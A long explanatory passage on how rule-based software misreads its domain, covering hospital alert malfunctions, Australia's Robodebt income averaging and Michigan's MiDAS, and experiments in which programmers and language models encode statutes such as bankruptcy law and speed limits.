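Brigham and Women's had developed its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. To find out, the researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospital software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. People with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is good evidence that other hospitals have these problems, but not of how many do.

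### Eye drops and a nasal spray

A drug's code can stay the same and still mislead an alert if the value set ignores how the patient takes the drug. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine malfunctions of this kind from several American health organizations. One was a false alarm about cyclosporine. Swallowed or injected, cyclosporine suppresses the immune system, and doctors have to monitor its level in the blood. As eye drops it treats dry eyes, and so little reaches the blood that monitoring is unnecessary. The alert was roughly:

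```
check_level(P)   if  takes(P, cyclosporine) and not recent_level(P)
```

When a doctor prescribes the eye drops, code 351291 enters the record. The drug database lists cyclosporine as the ingredient, and the value set accepts every form of that ingredient, so the first condition is true. The second is also true, because the patient never needed a blood level and the record contains none. The program then recommends a useless blood test. One user dismissed the alert with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The organization found the fault through such comments and limited the value set to forms that act on the whole body.

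A missed alarm involved varenicline, a tablet that helps people stop smoking. This alert was for smokers who were receiving no such help:

```
offer_help(P)   if  smokes(P) and not takes(P, cessation_drug)
```

The value set for `cessation_drug` included anything containing varenicline. That was correct until 2021, when American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The organization's drug database added the spray, and the value set automatically included it. If a smoker used the spray, the program counted them as already receiving help to stop smoking and did not show the alert. One of the researchers discovered this after he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and checked his organization's value sets.

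Whether an error in a value set causes a false alarm or a missed one depends on whether the rule has "not" in front of the condition:

| Error in the value set | Condition without "not" | Condition with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| A code is missing | Missed alarm: amiodarone's new code | False alarm: the empty antiplatelet class |
| A code does not belong | False alarm: cyclosporine eye drops | Missed alarm: varenicline nasal spray |

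The thyroid rule has one condition of each kind, so it can fail in two ways. If the pharmacy changes the code for amiodarone, the reminder disappears. If the laboratory changes the code for the TSH test, the reminder keeps appearing after the patient has had the test. The second fault also happened, at a hospital whose laboratory changed the test's code from "TSH" to "TSH3".

The amiodarone and varenicline cases make it hard to recommend one way of building value sets. A list of individual codes misses a new code until somebody adds it, while a list updated automatically by ingredient can include a new product that does not belong. Using drug names instead of numeric codes would have prevented the amiodarone fault but not the varenicline one, because the varenicline tablet and spray contain the same drug.

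### Why missing alerts last longer

At Brigham and Women's, users reported the two floods of false alarms almost immediately, while each of the two missing alerts went uncorrected for more than two years. Doctors can see that something is wrong when they are reminded to order a mammogram for a baby boy. But they have no reason to suspect a fault when a thyroid reminder is missing, because the reminder should not appear if the patient had the test recently or started the drug only a few months ago.

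Wright, Ai and colleagues classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018). Alerts fired when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18; the rest mostly displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. Users discovered 37 of the 68, but they rarely notice a missing alert, so the count of 18 probably understates how common missing alerts are. In one of these cases, a connection fault stopped a hospital's medical imaging alerts for four days, and nobody complained even though they normally fired more than 1,000 times a day.

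New and changed codes caused only some of the 68 malfunctions. Ten came from a new code or term, and six came from a change in the values a code could take, such as a switch from pounds to kilograms. More than half of the alerts had been wrong since the hospital switched them on, often because somebody had designed or entered the rule incorrectly.

### Counting how often alerts fire

The obvious way to detect a missing alert is to count. Automatic monitoring found the imaging fault, because the daily count dropped from over 1,000 to zero. Software can look for such changes with a running forecast, which in its simplest form is

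new forecast = α × today's count + (1 − α) × old forecast

For each alert, the software finds the value of α, between 0 and 1, that gives the best forecasts. The best α is low when an alert fires at a steady rate, because older counts are still informative, and higher when the rate has shifted, because the forecast then has to rely on recent days. Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, later ran a program of this type every week and flagged alerts with an α above 0.3.

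On 380 graphs that two of its staff had classified by eye, the program found six of the eight real changes (a sensitivity of 75%) and wrongly flagged 14 other graphs (a specificity of 96.2%). Checking the 20 flagged graphs takes much less work than checking all 380, but somebody still has to find out why each count changed, and the reason may be harmless, such as a new clinic opening.

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) describes a similar search through five years of records for 226 alerts at another organization. The search found 21 suspicious patterns, of which four were malfunctions and eight were false leads. The researchers could not classify the other nine. They considered expert inspection of the graphs robust but expensive.

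Counting works best for sudden changes that affect many patients. The amiodarone count stayed normal for a year and then declined gradually, which is harder to distinguish from an ordinary change in prescribing. The nasal spray would have suppressed the alert only for smokers with dry eyes, probably too few to show on a graph. If an alert has been wrong from the start, there is no normal count to compare against.

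Partners HealthCare dealt with this last problem in new alerts by running each one silently for at least two weeks before any doctor saw it. Staff compared the alert count with the number of patients they expected and read a sample of charts. Over two years they tested 248 new or revised alerts this way and found a fault or a significant possible improvement in 37% of them, even though all had already passed formal testing.

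Monitoring the codes can catch faults that counting alerts may miss. One hospital had a reminder about blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. An analyst noticed that prescriptions for one listed brand had suddenly fallen, and found that doctors had switched to a new brand missing from the value set. In the 2022 series, Wright and colleagues recommend an automatic warning whenever a drug database adds a new route for an existing drug. Such a warning would have flagged the varenicline spray when it was added, so staff would not have had to learn about it from an advertisement.

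### Shared lists and tests after upgrades

When several alerts share a value set, or list of codes, an error in it needs correcting only once. But at one hospital in the 2018 collection, an engineer edited a shared list of codes for coronary artery disease to repair one alert and broke another that used the same list. Sharing is safer if the software can show every rule that uses a list before anyone changes it. The studies recommend such tools but don't measure how many malfunctions they prevent.

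Applying a single policy to every list can also cause harm. One organization turned off warnings about duplicate drugs whenever the two drugs were given by different routes. The change was sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also removed the warning for patients receiving both an injected and an oral anticoagulant, a dangerous combination because both drugs reduce clotting.

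After an upgrade, hospitals can rerun tests on alerts that nobody meant to change. This should have caught the broken lead alert and the mammograms for baby boys. It would have caught the amiodarone fault only with the right test patient. A stored test record with code 40 would have passed, because the alert still worked for that code. The tester would have had to enter a new amiodarone prescription through the menu doctors used and backdate it by a year.

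Testing found only 5 of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection, but this figure understates what testing catches, because Wright and colleagues mostly left out faults that testers had caught before an alert went live. Better evidence comes from Partners HealthCare, where staff found problems in 18% of alerts in the first weeks after activation. Nearly all of these problems came from moving the alerts from the test system to the live one. The group then changed how it moved alerts and effectively eliminated many of these problems.

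### Alert reviews in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews have concentrated on alerts that fire too often. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One, a warning that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews revealed that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around the time of the surge, and that bedside nurses thought infection surveillance was somebody else's job.

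The interviews identified causes that inspecting the code could not have revealed. But the review started from alerts that users had seen and overridden, so it could not have found a missing alert like the thyroid reminder.

*Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction*, from 2026, describes an alert that a hospital developed in phases with several committees and staff groups. Despite this preparation, the alert fired 1,866 times in five days, and users dismissed it 91% of the time. It annoyed staff, and the hospital removed it within ten days. Brigham and Women's, by contrast, took 39 months to correct an alert that was failing to fire.

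An alert can also work as designed without helping patients. Trinkley, Simon and Rosenberg (2025), in *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, studied a warning about ten drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval, a measurement on an electrocardiogram. The alert fired when a doctor ordered one of the drugs for a patient who had previously had a corrected QT interval of at least 500 milliseconds. It correctly identified patients at higher risk. Across 178,097 hospital stays, the odds of a dangerously long interval after the order were 2.28 times as high for patients whose records set it off. But such intervals were no less common after the hospitals introduced the alert. The study was observational, so other changes over those years could have hidden a benefit. Doctors removed the order in 60% of cases, but in about a third they signed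 an order for the drug within 48 hours.

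## Robodebt and the meaning of fortnightly income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government calculated welfare debts by dividing people's pay into equal fortnightly amounts, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for doing so. Government lawyers had questioned the averaged figure before the scheme began, whereas nobody at the Boston hospital had noticed that the code for amiodarone no longer had the meaning the rule depended on.

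### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Australia calculates many of its benefits each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, so that people receive help when they earn little or nothing. A royal commission treated this fortnightly assessment as central to the purpose of the payments (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

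The tax office collects different information. Employers tell it how much they paid each worker during a financial year, which runs from July to June, and over what period. Robodebt compared these totals with what people had declared to Centrelink and asked them to explain any difference. For person P and fortnight F, its main rule was roughly:

```
income(P, F) = amount on payslip             if  P supplied accepted evidence
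income(P, F) = total pay / fortnights in     otherwise
               the employer's period
```

If the resulting income was too high for the benefit that P had received in that fortnight, the difference became a debt.

Suppose Erin is a student who receives a benefit from July to December and earns nothing. In January she leaves the benefit and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June she has earned $26,000. Her employer gives the whole financial year as her period of employment, so the software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000. In this example people can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 60 cents for each further dollar (real rates varied):

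reduction = 0.60 × (income − 150)

| Fortnights | Actual pay | Averaged pay | Correct reduction | Reduction after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 on benefit | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $510 |
| 13 in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | No benefit to reduce | No benefit to reduce |

If Erin's benefit was at least $510 a fortnight, the software calculates that she owes 13 × $510 = $6,630, although she owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $7,293.

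Both records in this example are correct. Erin told Centrelink she earned nothing from July to December, and her employer told the tax office she earned $26,000 that year. They differ because one covers half the year and the other covers all of it. The government planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, although a discrepancy did not necessarily mean anyone had been overpaid.

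If Erin's employer had entered January as her starting date, the software would have divided $26,000 by 13, put $2,000 in each of the right fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report employment dates more precisely than the financial year. Even exact dates wouldn't have protected people with irregular hours. In an article for Austaxpolicy, the social security researcher Peter Whiteford wrote that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time work, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

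In the terms of the Warsaw case, the requirement was that people repay only what they had been overpaid on their actual fortnightly income. The specification was to divide the pay an employer reported by the number of fortnights in the period. The domain assumption connecting them was that people earn the same amount in every fortnight of that period. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer reported.

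A model trained on earlier reviews might have predicted Erin's pay better than dividing by 26 did, but its prediction would still have been an estimate, and her entitlement depended on what she had actually earned.

### Putting the burden of proof on recipients

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had been comparing its records with the tax office's for years. Its officers used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. The department claimed a debt only after these checks.

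Robodebt made the recipient responsible for that investigation. If the recipient didn't provide acceptable evidence, the software used the average:

| What happened | Figure used for fortnightly income |
|---|---|
| Recipient supplied payslips that the department accepted | Amounts on the payslips |
| Recipient confirmed the employer's total for the year | Average |
| Letter went to an old address | Average |
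| Employer had closed and recipient had no payslips | Average |

This is a closed-world assumption about evidence, like the one that cleared Ada to borrow a library book. Robodebt treated Erin's pay as even because it had no accepted payslip that proved otherwise, and it raised a debt against her.

The second row of the table shows a separate misinterpretation. The first letter told people to go online and check the employer's name and the amount. Many confirmed the amount because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread it over the whole period and charge them based on the result.

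The department could have predicted how often it would use averages, because only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots. After a trial with about 1,000 people, the online system opened fully in September 2016, and the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

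People who did reply often struggled to prove their case. The debts went back up to five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. The letters left out the phone number of the team responsible because staff wanted to push people online. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so to object, someone in Erin's position would first have had to guess that the department had divided her salary by 26.

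Reversing the burden of proof also changed which errors were corrected. An officer who telephones an employer can correct a mistake whether or not the recipient has noticed it. Under Robodebt, a mistake remained unless the recipient received the letter, understood it, had kept the right papers and could cope with the website. The people least able to do this were the most likely to end up with a false debt. Some of them paid, and the department could not easily tell people who paid under pressure from those who agreed they owed the money.

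Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set debts aside because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other people's pay. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

The department also nearly avoided a ruling on averaging in the Federal Court. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it from other evidence instead of defending averaging. The new figure was zero, and the department hoped that this would end the case and leave the averaging rule uncorrected. A second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, ended that November when the court declared that averaged pay information could not establish a debt.

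### What officials knew

Averaging was a misinterpretation, because it did not measure the actual fortnightly income that the Act required. People who turn statutes into code can misread them by accident, but officials had several chances to learn that averaging was wrong:

| Date | Legal view | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging fits the Act | Human Services keeps developing the plan |
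| February 2015 | Officials pass on to ministers the advice that the plan needs new legislation | The proposal for Cabinet, ready by 3 March, omits averaging and states that no legislation is needed |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer approves averaging "as a last resort" but cites no law | Social Services gives the advice to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors write in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the draft finalized or acts on it |
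| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot establish Masterton's debt | Human Services reduces the debt to zero and seeks the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on it in November |

Officials pointed out that averaging was not new and that recipients could replace the average with real figures at any time. If recipients did not, the department argued, the average was the best evidence available. But staff had previously averaged pay only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate. The department also had legal powers to get payroll details from employers. Averaging was cheaper, and the planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

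The Cabinet proposal stated that the method of assessing income would not change, so a minister who read only the proposal would not have learned about the averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission. It found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct, on the balance of probabilities, but found too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

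The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The royal commission had criticised him for not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks, and it considered that this failure allowed Cabinet to be misled. The two findings are compatible because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

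Robodebt was therefore a choice as well as a misinterpretation, and the choice better explains why it lasted. Jackson's remedy for a misleading symbol is to write down what it is supposed to mean, and lawyers had done this for fortnightly income in 2014. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide, yet averaging continued for almost three more years. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement, wrote that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017 at the latest.

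The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have stopped the scheme. He reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and he was satisfied that its business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He had seen both the 2014 and the 2017 legal advice, along with a false explanation of why they differed, and decided not to question the legality of averaging in his report. His investigation therefore largely checked whether the software met its specification, and found that it did. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

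The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said that departments that automate decisions should explain them in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the business rules available to independent experts. An expert who had seen the division by 26 could have objected to it in 2015, but the government's own lawyers already had. The recommendation that legal advice should accompany any such proposal to Cabinet ministers therefore deals more directly with what went wrong.

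### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund about $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. Recipients had started a class action on the day the government stopped relying on averaging. It led to a further $112 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021.

That settlement did not last. The royal commission made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and these supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government signed a new agreement to pay up to $548.5 million more. The court approved it on 23 June 2026:

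| Purpose | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Running the payment scheme | $60 million |
| Legal costs | $13.5 million |

About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which takes longer but may pay much more. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died in such a case. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. The company that helped fund the litigation was awarded $35 million. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals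 court over payout* (2026) reported in August that the company had appealed.

The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had already run a similar system. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. MiDAS could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay. If the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer used. A claimant who did not reply could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

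The software took the inference one step further than Robodebt. It treated a mismatch in the records as an overpayment and the overpayment as a deliberate lie, although nothing in the records showed what the claimant had intended. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. In cases where staff had played some part, it reversed 44%. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped, but an error rate of 44% suggests that they didn't supervise the software well.

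Robodebt has no comparable error rate. The government claimed unlawful debts from the 433,000 people, but some of them did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose correctly recalculated debts were at least as large as the sums the government had taken from them. Michigan's 93% counts false findings of fraud, and some of those claimants may also have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

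## Experiments in turning law into code

Government lawyers knew that Robodebt's averaging did not fit the statute, but programmers can also encode a law incorrectly without anyone noticing. Researchers have studied how this happens by asking programmers to encode real laws and then checking the results. In one experiment, 13 of 15 programs mishandled a part of US bankruptcy law on which the courts agree, yet most of the programmers were willing to let their programs decide court cases.

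### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule banning vehicles from a park to explain why some legal questions have no settled answer. As Caputo explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), cars and motorcycles belong to the settled core of the word "vehicle", while bicycles, roller skates and pushchairs fall in its disputed edge, which Hart called the penumbra. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but the council that made the rule almost certainly did not mean to stop one from reaching a heart attack victim in the park.

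Hart called this property of language open texture. Adding definitions and exceptions does not remove it, because their words also have disputed edges. Hart's council could not list everything its word covered, just as McCarthy's rule writers could not list everything that might go wrong with a boat.

Courts deal with open texture one case at a time. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) illustrates this with an account by the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The ruling ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must also ban a fast motor scooter. It must allow a child's tricycle, which poses no such danger. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the judges may decide either way, and their decision will bind later courts.

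Each court ruling leaves fewer questions open. But a court can wait until somebody brings a case about an ambulance, while a program needs a value for `vehicle(ambulance)` as soon as an ambulance arrives. Its programmers must decide in advance what counts as a vehicle, or have the program ask the user or decline to answer.

### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a translation of much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose engine works backwards from a question, as the library's did. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained. Its first rule makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent was a citizen or "settled" there at the time. In simplified form:

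```
citizen(P)        if  born_in_uk(P) and born_after_act_began(P)
                      and parent(Q, P) and qualifies(Q, birth_date(P))
qualifies(Q, T)   if  citizen_on(Q, T)
qualifies(Q, T)   if  settled_on(Q, T)
```

Prolog uses negation as failure, which suits one section of the Act well. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody can show the contrary, the program treats the baby as a citizen, and if the parents turn out to be tourists, it withdraws that conclusion. Elsewhere, negation as failure is risky, because a missing record of a father's residence can lead the program to conclude that his child is not a citizen.

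The Act also contains vague, or "open-textured", terms. Applicants for naturalization must be of "good character", and whether somebody is settled depends partly on where they are "ordinarily resident". The program can prompt an official to decide whether such a term applies, then apply the Act's rules to the answer.

The legal scholar Philip Leith objected that statutes do not contain clear rules for a programmer to copy, because a statute's meaning depends on how courts and officials apply it. The nationality program could not settle this dispute, because it showed that one group could write a statute as rules, but not that another group would have written the same rules.

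### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues gave 15 teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and a law student with professional experience. The teams had up to five hours to build a web page that would ask people about their debts and predict whether the law applied to them, and every team finished early.

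The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. Simplified, it amounts to three rules:

```
survives(D)   if  from_fraud(D)
survives(D)   if  family_support(D)
survives(D)   if  student_debt(D) and not undue_hardship(D)
```

D is a single debt, and `undue_hardship(D)` is true if repaying it would impose undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependants. Courts consider each debt separately. Suppose Frank owes child support and a student loan. The child support survives his bankruptcy, but the court can cancel the loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship. A correct program has to advise him about both debts.

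Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. Some teams wrote a rule about people instead of debts, so anybody who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped when a user reported owing child support, so they would never have asked Frank about his loan. Other teams linked parts of the statute together and concluded that people could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling as students. One programmer thought this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it because the text appeared to mean it.

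Working with a law student did not prevent such errors. The law students described the statute correctly when they discussed it, but their instructions often left out what the program should do next. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud. The programmers treated these instructions as authoritative. When a law student pointed out that a program had jumped to the wrong question, their partner replied that any problem must be in the outline. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

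In one of the two successful teams, a computer scientist looked up the statute, found a legal charity's explanation and talked their partner out of a misreading. In the other, the law student kept returning to court decisions, learned what the programmer's files did, and eventually wrote the instructions as "if" and "else if" statements.

### What counts as undue hardship?

The statute does not define "undue hardship", and the courts use two tests. Most federal appeal circuits follow the *Brunner* standard, under which debtors must prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient. The teams dealt with the phrase as follows:

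| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it to the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Omitted it, so that no student debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Wrote a stricter and more exact test | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The nationality program also left the question of "good character" to its user, but an immigration official knows how the government assesses character, whereas few debtors have heard of *Brunner*. Three of the teams without a law student found the standard online, but none used it. The two teams that borrowed a definition from disability law did so even though it was about employers.

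The law students understood that the phrase was ambiguous and looked for conditions that a computer could test. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team's tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges also allow debtors some small recreation, such as a television or a pet. These substitutes would discourage people whom a court might help.

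Most participants trusted their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put theirs on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the use on a website, but none accepted the use in court. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused to let their tools decide cases, and one of them had built a correct tool.

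Six mixed teams are too few to show that lawyers do not help, because even a large benefit could have gone undetected. The participants were also students or recent graduates working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their products for decades.

Better testing could have caught many of the errors. One programmer remarked that their tool had only about ten possible outcomes, so a lawyer could check them all. This was a good suggestion, because three kinds of debt can occur in only eight combinations. Escher and colleagues found the faults by testing hypothetical debtors with different combinations of debt.

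### Fifty-two ways to enforce a speed limit

A speed limit seems easier to encode than hardship, since both the speed and the limit are numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers an hour of data from a commuter's Toyota Prius, along with the speed limits on the route. Working separately over two weeks, each programmer wrote a program to issue mock tickets.

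Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) identifies the programmers as computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent. A third received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

According to the Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit for the same journey. The strictest approach could give a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where the police had at most two cars. The written specification reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

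A short made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and seven successive readings are 29, 31, 32, 31, 29, 31 and 29:

| Rule for issuing tickets | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above 30 | 4 |
| One for each unbroken period above 30 | 2 |
| One for each period more than 5 mph above 30 | 0 |

All three programs treat 31 as more than 30. They differ in how they count offences and whether they ignore a small excess, and the speed limit does not determine either. These questions seldom arise in ordinary enforcement, because an officer measures a passing car once and usually tolerates an extra 5 or 10 mph. The law relies on the domain assumption that enforcement is occasional, which is false when speed is measured continuously. Tolerance is also practical, because the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

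An officer can also excuse a driver who is rushing somebody to hospital. As Hartzog told Ars Technica, a fully automated system has to provide for such circumstances in advance. An advantage of automation is that a single program treats every driver alike, whereas officers may not. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and in this experiment programmers with no legal training chose it. Shay and colleagues recommended that a body set standards for such systems, and they wanted the code to be open to inspection.

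After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that the one who said yes wanted a secret exemption for herself. The bankruptcy programmers were much more confident, perhaps because it is easier to imagine getting a speeding ticket than going bankrupt.

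People with legal training also encode the same law differently. In 2021 Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues reported an experiment in which legally trained coders independently encoded Australian copyright legislation. Agreeing on the key terms beforehand made their rules much more similar, but they still interpreted some provisions differently.

### The case for formalizing determinate law

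Defenders of legal software often argue that programmers should encode only determinate law, where officials would nearly always reach the same answer. Escher and colleagues attribute an influential version of this argument to the legal scholar Harry Surden, who considers personal income tax suitable for software because officials have little freedom in applying its rules. Other defenders contrast tax with criminal law, which often requires judgements about blame.

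The speed limit turned out to be less determinate than it looked, though a legislature that wanted automatic enforcement could settle the remaining questions. The rule about separate debts was determinate, and two teams encoded it correctly within hours, but most teams got it wrong. Choosing a determinate law therefore makes a correct program possible but not necessarily likely.

Better programming languages may help. Catala, a language designed for statutes, represents a general rule and its exceptions as

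(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c)

Here j is the condition for the general rule, c is its conclusion, and each e is an exception with a condition and conclusion of its own. If exactly one exception applies, its conclusion replaces c. Suppose the park rule forbids vehicles, with one exception that admits ambulances on a call and another that closes the park to everybody during storms:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
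| Car on an ordinary day | Forbidden by the general rule |
| Ambulance on a call | Allowed by the first exception |
| Ambulance on a call during a storm | Conflict error, because both exceptions apply |
| Pedestrian on an ordinary day | Empty error, because no rule applies |

The last two results improve on negation as failure, because the program reports a contradiction or a gap instead of answering "no". But the program still has to be told whether roller skates are vehicles, and if the programmer has decided that they are, it will not report that the question was open.

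Heydari and Leowald report that formalizing French law in Catala exposed a bug in the official software for family benefits, which had missed some fine distinctions. This is good evidence that formalization can help people check an existing program. Catala also lets programmers put each piece of code beside the legal text it represents, so a lawyer can compare the two. Most of the bankruptcy teams had no such comparison.

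*When logic lays down the law* (2018) goes further and proposes that logicians write the legal text itself, though only in well-delimited areas where removing ambiguity is desirable. Programmers could then no longer misread the English version. But legislators would have to understand the logical version before voting on it, and even short sentences can become very complicated in logic. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the standard example of a rule that people who are not wearing a tie or who are blond ought to leave the room. A full translation has to represent each state, its time and the act of leaving as separate objects. The translation is faithful, but Wiles concludes that "no lawyer will ever write it".

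Rules about what to do after breaking another rule are harder still to encode. In another example that Wiles discusses, a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. Once the owner gets a dog, the first rule still forbids the fence and the second requires it. A person would read the second rule as an exception to the first. Wiles's program cannot yet reason about obligations that follow a violation.

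### Language models as translators and clerks

Language models could do much of the translation that lawyers find laborious. Heydari and Leowald propose that a model translate statutes into an extended form of Catala and that a separate program, the verifier, check the result. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite a 2025 test by Gabriele Lorenzo, Aldo Pietromatera and Nils Holzenberger, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated French tax law. When the model was given a few examples to follow, 88.8% of the code it produced was syntactically valid.

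Code can follow the grammar of its programming language and still misstate the law. The proposed verifier would catch other errors, such as conflicting rules, cases with no defined answer, and operations on the wrong kind of object. But a rule that wrongly bars everyone who owes child support from bankruptcy could pass all these checks. Heydari and Leowald promise "provable correctness" for determinate law, but the proof guarantees only that an answer follows from the formalized rules, so someone must still establish that those rules match the statute.

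One possible check is to have a model translate the same text several times and compare the versions. Heydari and Leowald cite work outside law in which this method achieved 99% soundness. It should catch occasional slips, but it is less useful against a natural misreading, which can recur across versions. Several bankruptcy teams independently concluded that enrolling as a student would cancel a debt from fraud, so comparing their programs would have shown agreement instead of revealing the mistake.

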